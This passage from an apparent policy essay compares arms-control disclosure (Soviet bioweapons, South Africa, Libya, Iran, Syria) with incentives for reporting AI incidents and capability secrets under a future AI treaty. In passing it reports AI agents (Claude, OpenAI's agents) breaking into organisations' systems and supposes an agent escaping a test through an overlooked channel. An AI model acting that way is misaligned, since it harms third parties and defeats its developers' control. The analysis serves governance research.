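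With AI incidents, the developer would be the one paying. The organisations that Claude broke into had done nothing wrong, and two of them learned of it from Anthropic. A law that let developers avoid compensating victims by reporting promptly would leave the victims to pay for the developers' mistakes. It makes more sense to waive fines for a developer that reports quickly and tells its victims, but keep it liable for the damage. That liability would still discourage some reports, especially where the damage is large and nobody else is likely to find out.

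## Have states ever disclosed secret weapons programmes voluntarily?

South Africa, Libya and South Korea are among the states that have disclosed secret weapons programmes. Governments have a stronger reason to hide a weapons programme than an outbreak, because hiding an outbreak may save only a few weeks of trade, while a secret programme may provide a military advantage for decades. In the best-known disclosures, the secret had already lost much of its value, somebody else was close to exposing it, or a new government had replaced the one that kept it.

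### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it does not assign anyone to check compliance. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Britain's draft provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

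In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange declarations every year. These cover laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). A government faces no penalty for sending a false declaration or none at all.

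More governments are submitting declarations. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counted 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, but about 40 per cent of the convention's 189 members still submit nothing. The declarations also contain too little information to show whether a government is complying, a view CBW Events describes as widely shared. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, adds that few people analyse the declarations and that many are not public. A government that lied in its declaration would therefore run little risk of anyone noticing.

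The Soviet Union lied about its biological weapons programme. In late 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders approved a huge expansion of the programme. According to Leitenberg, it came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and for years Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The deception continued after annual declarations began in 1987.

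In October 1989 the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory fled to Britain and described the programme, which the declarations had not disclosed. From March 1990 the United States and Britain asked Mikhail Gorbachev's government, mostly in private, to shut it down. Their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

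These private approaches gave the Soviet Union an unusually good chance to admit the programme without a public penalty, but it did not do so. Gorbachev risked little by denying it, because the United States and Britain wanted him to stay in power and were reluctant to embarrass him. Admitting it would have meant fighting his generals, who were also lying to him about it, when his rule was at its weakest.

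Russia made a partial admission in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and under strong American pressure. According to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*, the deputy foreign minister said that "activities banned by the (1972) convention" had continued until March of that year. *Re-evaluating Russia's biological weapons policy* (2006) found that several other well-known Russian statements, read in context, admitted neither an offensive programme nor a breach of the convention.

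After further defections, Russia agreed in September 1992 to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories, but talks on arranging the visits continued until 1996 and failed. Western aid achieved more by paying for civilian and agricultural institutes to switch to legitimate work, which also gave outsiders access to them. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the US government still had concerns about Russia's biological research.

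The aid probably worked at the civilian institutes because their scientists needed new jobs and had little reason to keep the old programme secret. The army had its own budget, and it may have kept its laboratories closed to hide a continuing weapons programme or to protect other defence work. Outsiders cannot tell which.

### Nuclear weapons

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept inspections. If the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

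South Africa built six nuclear bombs before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building them did not violate the treaty. President F. W. de Klerk closed the programme in 1990, and workers took the bombs apart before the country joined in July 1991. The government then declared its enriched uranium to the IAEA without saying what it had been used for. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, as foreign suspicion was growing. Officials had destroyed the weapons documents by then, but they kept the enrichment plant's operating records and gave inspectors very wide access. The inspectors found no sign that any material was missing.

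South Africa's disclosure of its nuclear arsenal is probably the most complete on record. The country had little left to protect, because the war in Angola had ended, the Soviet threat had faded and the white-minority government was negotiating its own departure. South Africa was admitting something embarrassing that was not a treaty violation, as Canada did when it projected that it would miss its Paris target.

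Libya had been a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975 and violated it by secretly buying uranium-enrichment centrifuges and bomb designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libyan officials approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October the two countries had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched, and in December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

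Historians disagree about whether Libya acted because of the invasion, the captured ship or the prospect of the end to sanctions it had sought for years. All three fit the confession condition, since they made silence more dangerous or disclosure more rewarding. The programme was also far from producing a bomb, so Libya gave up less than a state with a working weapon would have.

Libya disclosed its nuclear weapons programme thoroughly but its chemical weapons programme only partly. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent in 2004. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared more mustard agent and artillery shells that his government had left out.

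South Korea's case was much smaller. In August 2004 it told the IAEA that scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000 and separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s. A bomb needs kilograms of either. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. It had recently accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires states to declare more of their nuclear research and lets inspectors visit more places. Inspectors had also found traces of plutonium and asked about the laser laboratory where the enrichment took place, so they might have discovered the experiments anyway. The IAEA's board called the failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern but did not send the case to the Security Council.

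An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in August 2002, when it revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. Inspectors then found almost two decades of undeclared activity. Iran gave the IAEA what it called a full account in October 2003, but left out its designs for a more advanced centrifuge. Libya's disclosures about the Khan network helped inspectors question Iran about its own purchases, much as one cartel member's confession exposes another member. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

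Iran also made one disclosure of its own, on 21 September 2009, when it told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, at Fordow. Four days later the United States, Britain and France announced that they had known about the plant for some time. Western officials concluded that Iran had disclosed the plant because it learned that they had found it.

The IAEA's board was more lenient with South Korea and Libya, which came forward, than with Iran. It never referred South Korea to the Security Council, and it reported Libya only for information, while praising its cooperation. Disclosure may not be the only reason for the difference, because Iran's work was larger and still going on, and South Korea was an American ally. The board also waited more than two years to report Iran while European governments negotiated with it. Nobody had promised South Korea leniency in advance, so the board's decision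 cannot explain why South Korea reported the experiments, though it may have encouraged other governments to do the same.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria disclosed its chemical weapons twice, under two different governments. Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, shortly after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It did so to avert American air strikes, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). The convention requires members to declare their weapons and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

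Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025) recounts that Syria's declaration that October listed 41 facilities at 23 sites. Foreign governments were at first fairly satisfied. A Canadian official told parliament that Canada, its main partners and the OPCW had compared the declaration with intelligence and judged it "pretty accurate", according to openparliament.ca. But a declaration that matches foreign intelligence may still leave out anything other governments don't know about.

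Reuters' *UN cites concerns over possible gaps in Syria's declared chemical arms* (2014) reported that Syria amended its declaration four times in the first year. Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022) put the total at 17 by January 2022. Some revisions are normal in a country at war, and a few omissions may have been honest mistakes, but Syria's air force also kept using sarin and chlorine. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights, including its vote.

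The threat of air strikes led Syria to make a large disclosure in 2013. All the chemicals it declared left the country the next year, and other states destroyed them. Once the threat had receded, losing its vote at the OPCW was too small a penalty to make Assad's government reveal the rest. Its behaviour resembles the partial confessions that Kaplow and Shavell tried to prevent.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, besides the 26 places Syria had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and collected dozens of boxes of documents. In May they also found dozens of undeclared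 bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026).

In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions that Syria had destroyed under supervision since 2014. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, described "important progress" at the members' annual conference in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

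The OPCW's members relaxed their conditions to reward Syria's cooperation. Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after resolving every outstanding issue. In November 2025, the members let the Executive Council restore those rights on the basis of progress alone. In May 2026, the OPCW reported that 19 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014 were still open. The change was sensible because the old rule punished the new government for its predecessor's secrets, but it also gave up much of the OPCW's leverage before inspectors had visited most of the suspected sites.

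The new government had good reasons to disclose. The weapons had killed its supporters and other Syrian civilians, and the documents could help convict officials of the old regime. Its ambassador told the Security Council that in this matter "we are the victims, not the perpetrators". A government that can blame its predecessor may gain from disclosure, even if disclosing the same facts would have ruined the predecessor.

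Syria's new government was willing to disclose, but it did not know everything Assad had hidden. Much of the information about suspected sites came from the OPCW. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo that the authorities had reported, and the authorities opened an investigation. The assumption that governments know most about their own failures is weaker when the people who knew about them have fled.

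### When openness is dangerous

A state may refuse inspections even if it has nothing illegal to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who can reliably find forbidden weapons will often see other things, such as weak defences, the location of leaders or the poor condition of an army. An adversary could use that information to attack. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

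Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Let q be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and p the chance that the other state detects one that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from having the new weapon, k the cost of trying to build it, and D the most that the other state could offer as a reward for keeping the agreement. If we ignore the discounting of future benefits, the agreement can deter cheating when

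[q + p(1 − q)] × D ≥ q × G − k

The left-hand side is a cheater's expected loss, because the reward ends if the effort is detected or if it succeeds and the weapon becomes known. The right-hand side is the expected gain minus the cost of trying.

Suppose q is 10 per cent, D is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The expected gain is 8, so the agreement needs at least a one-in-three chance of detection. Spies and satellites might provide that without inspectors. If they provide only 20 per cent, the state has to open some of its sites.

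If inspections that detect more than 60 per cent of efforts would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than honour the agreement, an agreement can still work at detection rates from 33 to 60 per cent. But if the weapon is worth 200 instead of 100, the minimum rate rises to about 89 per cent. That is above the 60 per cent limit, so no level of openness satisfies both states.

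The danger is that inspections can accidentally reveal other information. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon. The danger is greater where a forbidden activity is small, easy to disguise or housed on military bases, and smaller in a country with a free press and civilian laboratories, since much of what inspectors would see there is already public. South Korea could therefore open its laboratories to inspectors at much less risk than the Russian army could.

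Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It hid much of its biological programme and parts of its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow him. American intelligence agencies took the obstruction and the lack of evidence as signs of skilful concealment, which contributed to the invasion in 2003. Saddam later told American interrogators that he had also worried about looking weak to Iran, which was another reason openness was dangerous for his government even though it no longer had the weapons.

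The theory also explains why so many agreements cover things that can be counted from a distance. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman say that espionage could reliably verify the battleship limits, but Downs and colleagues cite evidence that the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations. Both accounts may be right, because an extra battleship is much easier to spot than extra tonnage on a known ship. If so, espionage provided less assurance than negotiators believed.

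A government considering disclosure must also weigh the risk that a rival will exploit its openness, which a treaty body cannot remove by promising not to punish. Events since these disclosures have made that fear harder to dismiss. NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow Gaddafi less than eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes, and North Korea cited Libya as a reason to keep its own. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack, which the agency denied, and then suspended cooperation with inspectors. Neither case proves that disclosure caused the attack, but the possibility may be enough to deter a government from opening its sites.

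### Keeping quiet about other states' violations

A state that discovers a violation may have its own reasons to keep it secret. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often want to reveal another state's breach but fear exposing how they learned of it. For example, publishing a satellite photograph reveals the camera's resolution, and publishing a detail known to only a few people endangers the informant among them.

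This secrecy makes hiding a violation less risky, because a foreign agency that detects a breach and says nothing imposes no penalty. Carnegie and Carson propose letting an international body receive the intelligence, protect its source and use it to direct inspections. According to PoliSciData, they found that governments shared more with the IAEA as it became better at protecting secrets, and that undeclared nuclear facilities became less common. The IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, so it is hard to say how much of the decline in undeclared facilities came from better protection of intelligence.

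Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing essential to verification but risky for both the agencies that provide information and the bodies that receive it. Governments can choose which rivals to expose, and their information can be wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA found that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Inspectors therefore need the skill and independence to reject false information.

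Governments also keep quiet about some of other states' violations to protect the treaty. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicity can weaken a treaty by showing how common cheating is and by making a violator look more threatening to its neighbours. Those neighbours may then start their own weapons programmes. Private pressure avoids this and lets the violator correct the breach without humiliation. The approaches to Gorbachev show its limits, since a government that knows its accusers want to avoid publicity can keep denying everything.

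### Does the pattern hold?

The table sets out seven disclosures against the three circumstances that might explain them.

| Disclosure | Had the secret lost its value? | Was exposure near? | Had the government changed? | How complete was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1992 | Partly | Yes, after defections | Yes | Partial |
| South Africa, 1993 | Yes | Suspicion was growing | No, but a change was coming | Nearly complete |
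| Libya, 2003 | Partly | Yes | No | Thorough on nuclear weapons, incomplete on chemical |
| South Korea, 2004 | Yes | Probably | No | Apparently complete |
| Iran, 2009 (Fordow) | No | Yes | No | One site |
| Syria, 2013 | No | Others had already accused it | No | Incomplete |
| Syria, 2025–26 | Yes, for the new rulers | Inspectors were already looking | Yes | Still under way |

Outsiders at least strongly suspected the secret in all seven cases, so none shows a government giving up a secret it still valued when nobody suspected it. How much a government revealed seems to have depended more on whether the secret still mattered to it than on outside suspicion. South Africa and South Korea told inspectors nearly everything about work that had already ended. Iran and Assad's Syria still wanted what they were hiding, and disclosed roughly what they thought others knew or could force them to reveal.

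A change of government helped disclosure in Syria, but less in Russia, where the officers who had run the biological programme kept their jobs. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between rivals possible. Disclosure, though, probably depends most on whether control of the secret passes to people who did not create it.

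These conclusions rest on a few cases, and it is easy to infer from a disclosure alone that the secret had already lost its value to the government. South Africa is the safest example, since it had dismantled its bombs well before the announcement. Libya is more doubtful because it was still buying centrifuge parts in the year it disclosed its programme, which suggests that at least some officials wanted to keep it.

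Successful concealment is a bigger difficulty because it leaves no case to study. We do not know how many governments faced the same pressures as those that disclosed and stayed silent. Seven disclosures might come from eight governments in that position or from forty, and the case for relying on confession would be much stronger if there were eight. The known cases can therefore show what usually accompanies disclosure, but not how often those circumstances lead to it.

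The same problem affects judgements about completeness. Syria's 2013 declaration looked accurate to well-informed governments at the time, and Libya's chemical declaration went uncorrected for seven years. Inspectors found many gaps in Syria's declaration while Assad was still in power, but they did not find the hidden bombs and rockets until after his government fell. Libya's undeclared shells also became known only under a new government.

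## Does the argument survive when the secret could decide the balance of power?

South Africa and South Korea disclosed weapons work that had already ended. A government whose secret could soon put it ahead of every rival would give up much more by disclosing it. A promise not to punish that government would probably not change its mind, because losing its lead would matter more to it than the penalty. The promise is more useful for accidents and other safety failures, because a government may benefit from sharing those.

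In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. He asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than any human would gain such a lead, and thought the answer depended largely on how quickly the machine improved. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, its owners would probably finish before any rival came close, but if the change took many years, several projects would probably advance together.

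### Could AI give one state a decisive lead?

The case for a decisive lead depends on AI systems doing AI research. A better system would help its owner build the next one sooner, so a small early lead could compound. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that if progress sped up in this way, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones, and that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects this and similar claims and lists ways a leading state might win, such as new weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating.

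Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive advantage. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out, the leading state would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. If a cyberattack disabled 95 per cent of an enemy's 400 warheads, the remaining 20 could still destroy 20 cities, probably more than any government would accept. Partly for this reason, Patell and Guest say in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that it is unclear whether a decisive advantage is possible at all. Even when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, the United States could not impose its will on the Soviet Union.

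The leader's advantage may also be too small to make it dominant. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that dominance depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals, so there may be no fixed level of ability at which a system becomes dominant. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that had only current systems, but not one whose systems were slightly behind. Rivals could also steal systems they cannot build themselves. The same paper puts AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level means a developer can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

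These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive. But a government decides whether to disclose based on how valuable it thinks its secret is, and it may believe the more dramatic forecasts.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A sharp acceleration in AI progress would strengthen the case for a decisive lead, and the best public evidence of one concerns Anthropic. Researchers from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, on well-specified tasks of the kind benchmarks can score, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

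Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. However, other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

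Google DeepMind's evidence is more mixed. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But by late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help has kept progress on trend while other sources of improvement became harder to find. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it contained measurements.

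If two developers both double their speed, the one behind stays the same number of months behind, but each of those months now represents twice as much progress. The leader's lead in months grows only if its rivals speed up less than it does.

The acceleration was also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably think the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Some of the evidence of acceleration came from models that Anthropic had not released. Inspectors who judged a country's progress by its public products could therefore badly underestimate what its developers had.

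### Adding the value of the secret

The basic confession condition compares the penalty for confessing, r, with the average penalty for silence, p × s. It leaves out V, the value of the secret while it is kept. Suppose disclosure forfeits all of V, because the treaty ends the programme or rivals copy it. A government that stays silent also loses V, but only if inspectors catch it. Leaving aside other costs, it will report only if

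p × s ≥ r + (1 − p) × V

The last term is the value a government can expect to keep by staying silent. Under a treaty that punishes nobody, r and s are both zero, so a calculating government will disclose a valuable secret only if it is certain to be caught.

An invented example shows how much V, the value of the secret, matters. The penalty is 0 for confessing and 10 for concealment, and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. On average, silence then brings a penalty of 5 and preserves half of V. Disclosure is at least as good as silence if V is 10 or less. If V is 100, silence preserves 50 on average, far more than the expected penalty of 5.

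| Value of the secret (V) | Minimum chance of detection for disclosure to pay | Extra benefit disclosure must bring if detection stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 50 | 83% | 20 |
| 100 | 91% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 495 |

A promise not to punish has little effect when V is this large. If V is 100, removing a penalty of 5 for confessing lowers the required chance of detection only from about 95 per cent to 91. A heavier penalty for concealment would do more, but at a 50 per cent chance of detection it would have to be as large as V, and no treaty has a penalty comparable to the loss of a decisive strategic advantage.

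### Letting the discloser keep part of the lead

An amnesty could let a government that confesses keep some of what it gained. In the example where V is 100, a government that stays silent has an even chance of keeping 100 or losing 10, so its expected gain is 45. If an amnesty lets it keep 45 per cent of its advantage, disclosure becomes just as attractive as silence.

But the amnesty also rewards governments for racing, because any government that breaks the rule and then confesses now gains 45 for certain. A government with poor secrecy, which inspectors would catch 90 per cent of the time, could previously expect to gain only 1 by cheating, so a programme that cost 5 to run was not worth starting until the amnesty was offered. Governments that obeyed the rule would also face a rival that had legally kept almost half of its lead, and some would conclude that they should have started a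 secret programme too.

### Detection has to come in time

The condition assumes that other states can punish a violator whenever they catch it. That assumption fails if the violator has already won. Patell and Guest explain that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which works only if the others can respond later. A decisive advantage could leave them unable to do so. So p has to be the chance of detecting the secret programme before it succeeds, rather than at any time.

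Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a secret programme. If the programme needs 24 months to succeed, they have about a 92 per cent chance of finding it in time, just enough to make disclosure worthwhile when V is 100 and the penalty for concealment is 10. If AI doubles the pace of research, the programme needs only 12 months and the chance falls to 72 per cent, which is far too low. The violator's incentive to confess also weakens as the programme nears success. With three months left, inspectors have only a 27 per cent chance of finding it.

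The Soviet biological weapons programme was not exposed until about eighteen years after it began expanding, but Western governments still had time to respond because the programme had not given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that disclosing information can carry risks even when the body receiving it cannot punish anyone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited the researchers in. The company gave them extensive access but kept the right to remove non-public information from what they published. It then redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

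The agreement allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything that its findings depended on. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also saw material it could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This information would help inspectors judge whether a lead could become decisive, since a bottleneck would slow the leader down. A rival could also use it to decide where to spend its own money, so it is difficult to publish the information for inspectors without helping competitors.

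Anthropic withheld much of the evidence but allowed the main conclusions to be published, including an unwelcome one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, while agreeing that catastrophic risks from them were low. Letting that conclusion through suggests that protecting V mattered more to Anthropic than avoiding embarrassment, although outsiders cannot check whether some of the missing material was embarrassing too. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to guard its methods that a government might not have.

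British members of parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied under the same title, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that the company could have a good reason not to publish material and still show it privately to a parliamentary committee.

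Confidentiality can reduce the loss from disclosure, because the discloser loses V only if the information reaches someone who can exploit it. Anthropic had already trusted METR with the evidence, but METR does not build competing models, whereas members of an arms control treaty are often each other's main rivals. A government would also have to trust every official who saw its report not to pass it on.

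### Reasons to disclose anyway

Fear of losing control of AI could lower V. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so using them to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. In the example, suppose success is worth 100 and losing control would do 100 of harm. A 20 per cent chance of losing control reduces the expected value of the secret to 60, and the government would still disclose only if the chance of detection were at least 86 per cent. An even chance of detection would be enough only if the government put the risk of losing control at 45 per cent or more. If losing control would do 900 of harm, that threshold would fall to 9 per cent.

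How much this helps depends on whether leaders believe the danger applies to their own project. A government that trusts its own scientists but fears a rival's accident has a reason to race. It could also respond to its fears by closing the programme without telling anyone. There are signs of shared concern. G7 foreign ministers discussed AI safety risks in November 2026, and Britain's prime minister has called for international agreement on four guardrails, according to a government answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But the G7 countries are mostly allies, so this is weak evidence of whether rivals would give up a secret.

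Doubt about whether a lead would be decisive also lowers V. Suppose a decisive advantage would be worth 1,000 and anything less would be worth nothing. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance of success should value its secret at 100, and V would fall to 10 only if it thought the chance was 1 per cent. With a larger prize, it would take more doubt to bring V down to the same level. Doubt also affects p. If the lead may turn out to be useful but not decisive, other states can still punish a violator they catch late, so some late detections count again.

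Dissenting officials and scientists raise p. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among six possible ways to check compliance. Whistleblower programmes have precedents and need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

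The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about a programme. If 1,000 people know and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in time, there is about a 63 per cent chance that somebody will. If only 50 people know, the chance is about 5 per cent. AI could reduce the chance of exposure by doing work that once required a large staff. A real workforce is also harder to predict, because colleagues influence one another and a government can choose people it trusts. Dissent inside a ministry may matter more if it persuades leaders that winning is not worth the risk, which would lower V.

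Rivals can also react to a suspected secret before they have proof, which acts as an informal penalty and adds to the expected loss from silence. Patell and Guest worry that states could start a preventive war if they believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. If there is a 10 per cent chance that suspicion leads to an attack in which the secretive government loses 450, the expected loss from silence rises by 45, exactly enough to make disclosure worthwhile in the example with V at 100.

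This is probably the strongest reply because the possible loss grows with the importance of the secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that bids for economic and military dominance could be destabilising. But Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree greatly about how likely preventive conflict is. Disclosure also removes the danger only if rivals believe that the government has revealed everything and stopped the programme. A government that reveals a powerful system but keeps it may confirm their fears.

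A promise not to use the system would not reassure rivals either. Patell and Guest explain that an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had gained the advantage, and a sincere one could change its mind or get new leaders. Rivals may also suspect governments that have nothing to confess. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Rivals could therefore suspect a government because of a company's work, even if the government doesn't know the details of that work.

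### Accidents are different from capability secrets

A government that reports an AI accident may lose much less than one that reveals how to build a stronger model. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test by sending messages through a channel its developers had overlooked. Other developers may have the same weakness, and their agents could cause damage across borders. Warning them makes everyone safer, including the country that had the accident, and they can warn that country when they find a problem. For such a warning, V is small and may even be negative, since keeping the secret leaves the country exposed to accidents elsewhere.

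METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and apart from the exceptions noted in the report, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic withheld far more from METR's later assessment, which concerned the speed of its research. The two exercises differed in kind and in participants, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the expectation that a developer will share information about dangerous behaviour more readily than information that helps rivals catch up.

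Lawmakers have mostly asked for the easier kind of disclosure, which doesn't require a company to explain how it makes its models more capable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the British parliament's science committee asked ministers what reporting requirements covered such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Another committee planned to ask developers whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, unauthorised copying and evidence that human control may be failing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Byrne's later request for the full METR report did involve information about how a company makes its models more capable, and Anthropic refused it.

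The two categories overlap, however. A report that a model broke into a well-defended computer is a warning to others, but it also shows what the model can do. A detailed account of the cause may reveal how the developer trained the model. Developers can remove some of these details, but the warning becomes useless if they remove too many.

If a government has broken a treaty by secretly training a forbidden model, reporting an accident with that model could expose the whole programme. Suppose the secret is worth 100 to the government and a report creates a 30 per cent chance that others will discover it. The government then expects to lose 30 by reporting, even if there is no penalty, so it gains from reporting only if the safety benefit is worth more than 30. Developers working in the open lose little by sharing their accidents, but a government with a secret programme may stay silent even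 about an accident that threatens other countries.

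## How could an AI agreement encourage disclosure without rewarding cheating?

Researchers who design AI treaties have written far more about catching violators than about how to treat those that confess. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute provide the most detailed proposal, a full draft treaty with commentary titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans until it can be done safely.

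The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for leading models in 2025. A government would have to report any run above 10²² operations in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and a technical body would collect the reports.

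Within 120 days, governments would also have to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would then update the register every 90 days. A government that discovered a run above the limits would have to report and stop it.

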